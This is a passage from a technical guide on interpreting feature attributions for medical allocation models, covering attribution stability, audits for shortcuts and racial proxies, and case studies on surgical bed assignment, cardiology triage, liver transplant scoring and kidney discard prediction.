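A tie means only that these models don't show which input ranks higher. A small number of models will produce ties between inputs that differ in importance, and can also produce false differences between equally important ones. The paper suggests a first check with five models, but the usual cut-off for five is 2.78, and using 1.96 would wrongly separate about 12% of equally important pairs.

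### Reporting correlated inputs as a group

Averaging has a side effect that matters for correlated inputs. Suppose a hospital trains three versions of a model and calculates attributions for the same patient:

| Model | Creatinine | Urea | Both kidney markers | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

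The top input is creatinine in the first model, urea in the second and age in the third. Averaging the attributions across the models ranks age first, because the credit for kidney information is split between creatinine and urea. But those two inputs together contribute more than age in every model. Reporting them as tied would not correct the ranking, since both would still be below age.

Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total with a warning that the order within the group is unstable. For this patient, the report could read: "Kidney markers (creatinine and urea) added 0.80 and age added 0.50. The split between creatinine and urea varies between versions of the model." Real totals will vary more than in this example, so the analyst should check how much the group's total varies before calling it stable.

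For a global ranking, the analyst should add the group's signed attributions for each patient, then average the absolute values of these sums across patients. If creatinine adds 1 and urea subtracts 1 for every patient, the group's net contribution is always zero, but adding the two features' average absolute attributions would give 2.

An average over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may not describe the model that scored the patient. If that model splits only on creatinine, a report that credits both markers equally would hide that a mistyped creatinine result could have changed the decision. For questions about a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving its own attributions, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. If the hospital instead scores patients with the average output of all the models, the average of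 their Shapley values does describe the deployed system, provided that all the models use the same reference patients and output scale. This is because the Shapley values of an averaged output are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values.

### Deciding what a disagreement means

When two attributions disagree, an analyst can work through the possible causes in order, starting with the cheapest to check.

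1. Confirm that both attributions explain the same version of the model, the same patient and the same output, with the same reference and the same rule for filling in absent inputs. If they don't, recalculate one to match the other. If the disagreement disappears, the two were answering different questions, and the analyst should keep the one that fits the question at hand.

2. Repeat each calculation on the same model with new random samples. If the order changes between runs, use more samples, and treat the inputs as tied if it still doesn't settle.

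3. If two methods still disagree about one model, change the disputed inputs and score the patient again, first separately and then together. Reject an attribution that credits an input to which the model never responds. If the inputs matter mainly in combination, the methods are probably dividing a joint effect differently, and the report should describe that effect instead of choosing a winner.

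4. If the disagreement is between two versions of a model, ask which version the question is about. To explain a past decision, use the version that made it, which the hospital can do only if it has kept a copy. A different attribution from a later version is not evidence that the earlier one was wrong.

5. If the question is about the training procedure, such as whether next year's model is likely to rely on the same inputs, train at least 25 models and calculate their attributions on one fixed set of patients. Use the formula above to see whether close pairs need more models, and report as a group any correlated inputs whose order remains uncertain.

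The fifth step can fail without warning. If XGBoost uses every row and column for every tree, changing the random seed has no effect. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models this way, and all gave identical rankings. XGBoost uses every row by default (a share of 1), although the paper gives the default as 0.8. An analyst who changes only the seed could therefore train the same model 25 times and conclude that its ranking is perfectly stable. Training each model on a different random sample of patients avoids this.

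A more direct check is to apply the allocation rule to each retrained model's scores and count how many patients get a different decision. If creatinine and urea swap places in the ranking but the same patients get beds, the disagreement affects only the explanation. If a patient gets a bed under 13 of the 25 models and is refused under the other 12, the decision depended on chance differences in training, and changing the attribution method won't fix that.

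## Auditing a medical model for inputs it should not rely on

A correct and stable attribution may show that the model relies on something no clinician would accept as a reason. This could be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without a valid medical reason, such as the style of lettering on an X-ray. It could also be a proxy, an input that carries information about a characteristic the model is not given, such as a postcode that largely reveals race. An auditor can look for both in four steps.

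1. Before looking at any attributions, list the inputs the model should not rely on and anything in the data that could stand in for them.

2. Compute attributions separately for each patient group, hospital, department and scanner, with the same reference throughout, and compare the averages.

3. Inspect individual cases with surprising attributions, such as a scan where most of the credit falls outside the body.

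4. Confirm each suspicion by changing the suspect input and re-scoring the patient, or by testing the model at a hospital where the shortcut shouldn't work.

For chest X-rays, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names patient positioning and text annotations as typical shortcuts. For blood results and other records, shortcuts might include insurance type, the department that ordered a test, and whether anyone ordered it.

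Some suspected shortcuts can be checked for before the medical model is trained. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the X-rays labelled COVID-19 from the rest, the label is linked to that property. This test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts based on properties that the detectives don't cover.

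### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone placed a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 86.1% of the time, counting ties as half.

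The network trained on both hospitals did this 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from the two combined. Within each hospital, the figure was only 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH. Much of the combined result therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart. An auditor can make this comparison without data from a third hospital.

To test the explanation, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They tested the resulting networks on X-rays from the same two hospitals and from Indiana.

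| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Correct rankings, same hospitals | Correct rankings, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 90% | 64% |
| 9% / 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% / 5% | 74% | 73% |
| 1% / 9% | 81% | 70% |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 85% | 68% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks seemed to perform at the two training hospitals, but their performance in Indiana did not improve. It is less certain whether the shortcut made them worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

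The attributions came from a separate network, which the researchers trained to identify each image's hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image and a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because in a set of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

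These heatmaps show how a network *could* recognise the hospital. They explain a different network from the pneumonia one, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates showed that the pneumonia networks did use differences between the hospitals, but it couldn't show which part of the image identified the hospital.

A shortcut can also arise within a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to discover that the emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and stored its X-rays with the colours inverted. A radiographer could probably have told them this at the start, so it is worth involving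 the people who collect the data when listing suspect inputs.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 models

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) audited networks built like many published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from scientific articles and websites and the negative ones from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources could reveal the label.

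The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers found the same drop in simpler models, so the networks' complexity probably wasn't the cause. Differences in labeling probably weren't either, because the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, but the drop didn't show which shortcuts the networks used.

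The researchers used expected gradients, described earlier, to find inputs the model might be wrongly relying on, with COVID-negative training images as references. The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left/right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the shoulders.

The researchers then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

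| Change | Effect on the log-odds of COVID-19 | Random changes with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The counts in the last column follow from the paper's p-values. An increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million, although the patient's lungs are unchanged. The random patches serve as a baseline because any pasted patch can change a network's output, and the marker changed it much more than a typical random patch did. These figures come from single examples, so they don't show how many patients a shortcut affects. To measure that, an auditor should repeat the swap on several hundred images and count the decisions that change.

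DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the markers and image borders, but it also changed how opaque the lungs looked, as real disease would. The detectors may therefore have used some genuine signs of COVID-19 alongside the shortcuts.

A model that performs well at another hospital may still rely on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work there too. In the same study, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a detector can use it and pass the external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on the tube to detect the condition could do well at every hospital and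 still miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Audits since 2025

Newer audits calculate attributions directly from edited inputs. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) examined Sybil, a network that predicts a person's lung cancer risk from a single CT scan. They trained a generative model to replace a nodule, a small growth in the lung, with realistic healthy tissue. A patient with three nodules then has eight versions of the scan, one for every combination of nodules present and absent. They ran Sybil on all eight to calculate a Shapley value for each nodule, in log-odds, and a separate value for the joint effect of each pair.

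The researchers also inserted a nodule known to be malignant or benign at different places in another person's scan and recorded how the log-odds changed. Sybil often distinguished malignant nodules from benign ones, as a radiologist would. But it also reacted strongly to artefacts with no clinical meaning, and its response to a nodule depended on how central it was.

These conclusions depend on the network responding to the edited scans as it would to real ones. Two radiologists tried to tell 20 cubes of real healthy tissue from 20 edited ones and were right 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The test was small, and a network might still detect traces of editing that radiologists can't see.

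Few auditors could repeat this on other kinds of scan. According to *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), chest X-rays are the only medical images with both large public sets of expert markings and public models that can edit a chosen region. One of these models, *RoentMod* (2025), is designed to identify and correct shortcuts. Because it is unclear what a correct attribution for a wrong answer would look like, *Rethinking Visual Attribution* evaluates attributions only on cases the model gets right, which leaves out many of the cases an auditor most wants to understand.

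In a study of pneumonia in children, *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reduces each attribution map to one number, the share of absolute attribution that falls outside the patient's body. To find surprising cases, an auditor could sort thousands of X-rays by this share and start with the highest. The paper uses the number only as a description and doesn't draw conclusions from it about whether the model is clinically valid. Sorting by this share would also miss any shortcut inside the body's outline, such as a chest tube.

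When testing a model at another hospital, an auditor should test the allocation rule as well as the scores. At Stanford, the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained at the NIH still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lungs above X-rays without it more than 82% of the time. But the cut-off they had tuned at the NIH caught only 0.8% of the cases with fluid at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. If a hospital used a cut-off that performed this badly to decide who gets a bed, it would miss almost every patient with fluid in the lungs.

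Attributions can also shift between hospitals without showing that anything is wrong. For five of the six abnormalities compared, the same network's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a shift can reveal a change of setting but does not show whether the decisions have become less reliable.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

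DeGrave and colleagues knew that something was wrong, and they could recognise a left/right marker when a map highlighted one. An auditor may have neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation by planting shortcuts in training images, including X-rays of hands and knees. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one case, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty.

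The researchers counted a network as faulty only if adding the shortcut to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them to the class linked to the shortcut. In a normal network, fewer than 10% moved. They then compared attribution maps using a similarity score, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the faulty network's maps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods. Such maps can help an auditor who has already thought to check the tag. But the normal network's maps also resembled the ideal map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network ignored the tag. Some methods highlight sharp edges and high contrast regardless of what the network has learned, and a tag has both. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't establish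 that the network relies on it, but it is a reason to run a swap test.

An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those, the faulty and normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. The researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. By their scale, 0.35 to 0.39 means the maps differed quite a lot, but an auditor usually has no normal network to compare with, and the difference wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

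They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median answers for a faulty classifier were:

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
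| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Attribution maps made people more doubtful of the classifier, but not enough to reject it, even after a warning. Only people who received a warning and saw concept scores rejected it. These scores came from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names in advance, so people could check the suspected shortcut directly. The result may not apply to radiologists examining X-rays, but it doesn't suggest that a reviewer will spot a fault just by looking at maps.

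Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected visible shortcut by choosing images that contain it and explaining the model's score for the class it is linked to. In the hand example, that means explaining the "before puberty" score on X-rays with the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare different types of method on that task. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) grouped attribution maps from chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin images to find several shortcuts at once. Grouping lets an auditor look for patterns across a whole dataset, which seems more promising than studying one map at a time. The auditor still has to identify each pattern and test whether the model uses it.

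A developer can also build a model so that its attributions mislead an auditor.

### Race, sex and their proxies

Developers often leave race out of a model's inputs to try to make the model fair. Kusner and Loftus discuss this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. However, other inputs can carry the same information. For example, race is often easy to predict from an address, according to another article in the reader.

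If race is not an input, an attribution that describes the model must give it zero. Comparing attributions by group can show what the zero hides. With additive attributions and one fixed reference, the gap between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the gaps between their average attributions. In a made-up model that scores patients in log-odds:

| Input | Average attribution, group A | Average attribution, group B | Gap |
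|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Age | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Earlier hospital visits | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0.7 |

Group B's scores are 0.7 lower on average, mostly because its members made fewer earlier hospital visits. If they made fewer visits because they were healthier, the lower scores may be right. If they were just as ill but lived further from a hospital, the model is giving them low priority because they had poor access to care. The attributions are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs separate evidence about how ill the patients were. If several proxies are correlated, the auditor should also add up their attributions.

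The model doesn't take race as an input, so changing race in the record and re-scoring the patient can't settle the question. An auditor could instead ask what the patient's score would have been if the patient had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group membership had changed too. Kusner and Loftus recommend causal models for such questions but warn that many causal models can fit the same data. The answer therefore depends on expert knowledge and assumptions that the auditor has to state.

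Even when a protected characteristic is an input, a low attribution doesn't prove that the model's decisions are independent of it. *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study that found that gender had low importance in a bank's credit model and concluded that the bank didn't depend too much on gender. That conclusion doesn't follow, because income or occupation could carry the same information. A high attribution doesn't prove discrimination either, since age and sex can be medically relevant.

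Meng and colleagues trained networks to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays. Demographic inputs were important to the predictions, and their importance differed substantially between patient groups, so the researchers questioned whether the networks should use them. They still judged the networks generally fair, using measures based on how well a network ranks patients. Such measures can miss unequal treatment. If a model took one point off the score of everyone in a group, it would rank patients within that group just as well as before, but fewer of them would reach the cut-off for a bed.

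An auditor may not be able to see the proxy in an image. Networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in ways that people can't see, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). The paper's method divides each image into regions and ranks them by average attribution in three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. If the audited network ranks regions more like the sex predictor than the balanced network does, those regions may be shortcuts. The auditor then has to test them, because a region can matter for both sex and disease.

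### The care-management case

The best-known audit of a medical allocation model found a fault that no input attribution could have shown. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such models to about 200 million people a year.

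At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of risk score, the cut-off for qualifying automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers then simulated a fairer rule by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

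The fault lay in the target, because the developer had trained the model to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to poverty-related barriers to care, discrimination and mistrust as reasons. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

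The model worked well by its own standard, which was predicting costs, and its predictions showed little sign of racial bias. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

An attribution shows how inputs produce a prediction, but it doesn't test whether the model is predicting the right thing. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one had $8,000 of care last year and the other had $5,000. An attribution for a cost model might correctly show that lower past costs reduced the second patient's score. Comparing attributions across groups might even show that past costs lowered Black patients' scores. But low past costs do predict low future costs, so these attributions would not reveal that cost was the wrong target.

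The researchers found the fault by taking patients with equal scores and comparing their health, which the model had not been trained to predict. An auditor can make the same comparison using diagnoses, blood results or later emergencies, and needs only each patient's score, group and records.

To confirm that the target was responsible, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

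| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group accounted for less of the total cost but more of the illness, which is closer to what the programme was meant to address.

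Doctors had done little to correct the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The inputs stayed the same, but the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

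## Attribution applied to hospital beds, donor organs and triage

Developers of allocation models often publish a chart of the most important inputs next to the accuracy figures. The chart's usefulness depends on how well the model performs, what it learned to predict and how the developers computed the importance scores. All three matter for Neuro-TACTIC, the model by Naser and colleagues that assigns patients to a ward, an intermediate unit or intensive care after planned brain surgery.

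### Three levels of care after brain surgery

The researchers trained the model on 1,072 patients in Heidelberg and later tested it on 81 more. They labelled each patient by what happened after the operation. Patients who needed interventions such as resuscitation, reintubation or an immediate second operation counted as intensive-care cases (12.4% of the 1,072). Those with milder events, such as a seizure, counted as intermediate cases (24.7%), and the rest as ward patients. Only six of the 81 test patients had an intensive-care event.

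Neuro-TACTIC was not very accurate. On AUCµ, a ranking measure for models with several classes, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Neuro-TACTIC scored 0.67 in cross-validation and 0.60 on the 81 new patients. The researchers call it a proof of concept and don't recommend letting it make decisions on its own.

At the chosen cost setting of 0.975, the length of the operation ranked first by both gain and SHAP, followed by tumour volume, the patient's position during surgery, body mass index and age. Because nobody knows the length of an operation until it ends, the model can help choose a bed after surgery but not plan beds beforehand.

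Naser and colleagues point out that earlier studies identified many of the same risk factors. But the study that shares the most factors with theirs used part of the same dataset, so its agreement adds little support for their findings.

The labels also partly record what doctors did. By far the most common intermediate event was an intravenous drug for high blood pressure, which 23.5% of training patients but only 7.4% of test patients received. If the hospital's doctors had become less willing to give these drugs, two equally ill patients could have different labels, and the attributions would partly describe old prescribing habits.

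In addition, surgeons and anaesthetists had already judged all 1,072 patients to be high-risk and sent them to intensive care. This selection can distort an input's importance. A fit patient among them is probably there for some other reason, such as a difficult tumour, so fitness may look less protective than it is.

### Gain rises while SHAP falls

A higher cost setting raises the penalty for giving a patient too little monitoring. Naser and colleagues retrained the model at settings from 0.5 to 1.5 and tracked its top four inputs. As the setting rose, the gain of all four inputs increased, but their average absolute SHAP values were highest at the lower settings. They concluded that the model relies more on these inputs when the penalty for too little monitoring is high, and that small changes in them matter more to individual patients when staff are scarce.

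The rise in gain may come from the cost setting itself, because the cost setting is part of the loss and gain is measured in units of loss. The paper doesn't discuss this explanation, but it follows from the formula for gain. In the earlier example, splitting 20 patients at a lactate of 4 gave a gain of 2.57. If every error cost twice as much, G and H would both double and the gain would rise to 6.0, even though the split would divide the patients in the same way. The corrections in the two leaves would grow only from 0.86 to 1. Gains at different cost settings may therefore not be on the same scale.

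Whether this happened in Neuro-TACTIC depends on how the setting enters the loss. One way to check is to divide each input's total gain by the total for all inputs at the same setting. This removes most of the change in scale but keeps any real shift in reliance from one input to another.

The paper also describes gain as the total that each input contributes, but the command it quotes returns the average gain per split, which can rank an input first because of a single large split.

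The SHAP values have a different problem. The model gives each patient three scores, one per class, and the researchers averaged the absolute attributions over all three. These made-up attributions for one patient show what that can do:

| Input | Ward score | Intermediate score | Intensive-care score | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tumour volume | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
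| Age | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.25 | 0.15 |

Body mass index ranks first, although it raises all three scores equally and so can't affect which bed the patient gets. Age, the only input that favours intensive care over both alternatives, ranks last. Explaining the difference between two classes' scores, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

The SHAP values looked similar in the 1,072 patients and the 81 new ones, which the researchers took as confirmation that the model generalises. But SHAP values don't depend on the patients' outcomes, so the similarity shows only that the model received similar inputs. If someone shuffled the outcomes of the 81 patients, the predictions would be no better than chance, but the SHAP values would stay the same.

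Generalisation should be judged by accuracy, which fell. For intensive care, the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct, dropped from 0.36 to 0.22. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only six cases. The chart shows which inputs affect the scores of a weak model, so it is poor evidence about what puts patients at risk.

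### Heart measurements that rank high and predict little

A small cardiology study shows how a group of inputs can dominate an importance chart without being very useful. In *Enhancing tertiary cardiology triage with vectorcardiographic features*, da Costa, Uemoto and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients referred to a heart hospital in São Paulo needed specialist care. Of the 274 patients, 51 had an adverse outcome. The inputs were known risk factors, standard electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements, and newer measurements that reconstruct the heart's electrical activity in three dimensions.

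The XGBoost model ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it 67.6% of the time. The reported percentages fit a test set of 82 patients, in which the model flagged 16 of the 17 with the outcome but also 45 of the 65 without it.

The researchers concluded from the gain chart that the model relies heavily on the newer measurements. The table lists some of the highest-ranked inputs and how clearly each one differed between patients with and without the outcome. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

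| Input | Kind | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Continuous | 9.4% | 0.001 |
| Ventricular gradient, size (newer) | Continuous | 8.6% | 0.001 |
| Corrected QT interval (standard ECG) | Continuous | 7.5% | 0.312 |
| Ventricular gradient, elevation (newer) | Continuous | 7.3% | 0.864 |
| Ventricular gradient, azimuth (newer) | Continuous | 6.9% | 0.179 |
| PR interval (standard ECG) | Continuous | 5.8% | 0.757 |
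| Earlier procedure to open a coronary artery | Yes or no | 5.1% | below 0.001 |

An earlier artery procedure was much more common among patients with the outcome (39.2%) than among those without it (9.0%). It still had less gain than four continuous inputs that showed no significant difference between the two groups. Gain is biased towards inputs with many possible split points, so we would expect this result, though some of the four may matter in combination with other inputs. SHAP ranked the procedure fourth.

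Training separate models is a better way to test the newer measurements. A model that used only them ranked patients correctly 54.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Models that used only standard ECG measurements or only risk factors scored 59.5% and 62.5%, respectively. The researchers didn't train a model on risk factors and standard measurements together, so the newer ones may have added little to the combined model's 67.6%. That figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points because the test set had only 17 positive cases.

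The paper describes gain as an average improvement, the opposite of the mistake in the Neuro-TACTIC paper. Its percentages look more like the share of total gain that XGBoost reports in R, which the researchers used for at least part of the work.

Age ranked first by gain and second by SHAP, and da Costa and colleagues warn that this could lead to too many referrals of older patients. An auditor could measure the risk by counting how many patients the model flags at each age and how many of those patients turn out to need specialist care.

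### The British liver score and younger patients

We can learn a good deal about some allocation scores without any attribution method. Britain's Transplant Benefit Score for livers is a patient's expected survival with a transplant minus their expected survival without one. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) counts only the first five years of each. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how statisticians used registry data to build a separate model for each survival estimate, then simulated the resulting allocation on patients whose data had not been used to build the models.

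The score has drawn criticism for favouring older patients. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations to the scheme's five-year review, quotes a modelling study by Attia and colleagues (2024). That study used records from Scotland's liver transplant unit, combined with synthetic data, for 1,808 patients ill enough to be listed. Its median predictions, in days, were:

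| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 | +26 |
| Survival without one | 861 | 263 | −598 |
| Transplant benefit | 706 | 1,317 | +611 |

The older group's predicted benefit is almost twice as large, and nearly all of the difference comes from survival without a transplant, though this breakdown is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. Yet the two groups were equally ill on the standard severity scores, with a median of 16 on the American MELD scale in both.

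The dispute is about whether older patients really die that much sooner than equally ill younger ones if they don't get a liver. Attia and colleagues warn that limited follow-up and biases in waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. Attribution could show that age raises the score, but checking the prediction requires data on what happened to patients who waited.

The formula also works against younger patients because it counts only the first five years of survival and ignores the decades they might live afterward. Five years is 1,826 days, so nobody's benefit can exceed 1,826 minus their expected days without a transplant. For a younger patient with the median 861 expected days, the maximum is 965, which is well below the older group's median benefit of 1,317 even if the transplant is certain to succeed.

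Attribution to patient data would not reveal the effect of the five-year limit, because the limit is the same for everyone and isn't an input. The charities say the scheme adopted it because longer-term data were lacking, and they want more weight on the years beyond it. A longer period would raise expected survival both with and without a transplant, so someone would have to recalculate the scores and rank the patients again to find out who would move up the list.

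Subtraction can't show which patient characteristics produce each half of the score, and the charities complain that the weights are unclear. NHS Blood and Transplant also changes the weights. It updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the effect was statistically significant. Anyone explaining an offer made in April 2023 therefore has to use a version of the score that includes that effect.

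The official review is complete. Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the modelling study, will lead the changes, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*. The charity PSC Support agreed in *NLOS*, its reply to the review committee, that the scheme needs to change. It also endorsed the recommendations meant to help people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease.

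NHSBT's statisticians are helping to put the changes into effect "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged" (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). That will be hard with a fixed number of livers, because moving one patient up the ranking moves another down. The charities accept that fewer people have died waiting under the present scheme, so any new formula also has to preserve that improvement.

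### Predicting which kidneys go unused

Models can also learn from surgeons' decisions to accept or refuse organs, and the models' attributions then describe those decisions. *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning* (Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues, 2026) used records of 4,080 German donors, including 929 (22.8%) from whom surgeons transplanted neither kidney. The aim was to recognise such cases early enough to offer the kidneys more widely or improve their condition with a machine.

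The researchers compared five types of model and an average of the best four. Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs in log-odds, ranked donors correctly 86.1% of the time. The average did so 87.0% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. The simpler model seems preferable because the difference is so small and its weights can be read directly. But each model used roughly 500 inputs, too many for anyone to take in at once.

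SHAP ranked the donor's age first in every model except the single decision tree, where it came second. In three models, including the averaged model, age had about twice the attribution of the next input. This comparison probably overstates age's relative importance, because the data contain several versions of each kidney marker, such as the lowest, highest and last creatinine. The attribution for kidney function is therefore split among many inputs. In the averaged model, seven of the other nine inputs in the top ten were kidney markers. Adding up their signed attributions for each donor would show whether kidney function as a whole matters more than age.

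A search program picked the inputs for each type of model, and the sets for different types overlapped hardly more than random sets of the same size. Schliephacke and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into whether a particular input appears in a top ten. SHAP and the models' own importance measures agreed on nine of the top ten inputs for logistic regression and the random forest, but on only six for XGBoost.

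The creatinine figures may also contain a unit error. The paper's summary table gives the typical lowest creatinine as 0.78 and the typical last one as 79.6, both in micromoles per litre. The first figure makes sense only in milligrams per decilitre, which would make it about 69 micromoles per litre. The researchers mention that German regions use different units. The error may be confined to the table, but an auditor should check before interpreting any attribution to creatinine.

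A high attribution for age shows that age helps to predict refusal, but not that the refused older kidneys would have failed, because nobody transplanted them. Schliephacke and colleagues acknowledge that the models learn how people currently decide and could reinforce that behaviour. For example, a warning that a kidney will probably be refused might persuade the next surgeon to refuse it.

### Ranking hospitals by their willingness to accept a kidney

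Berry, Görgülü and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Hard-to-Place Kidney Allocation*, used American data to predict which transplant centre would accept a given kidney. The idea is to offer hard-to-place kidneys first to the centres most likely to take them, since a kidney deteriorates while centres refuse it one after another. The researchers measured how many centres would refuse before one accepted:

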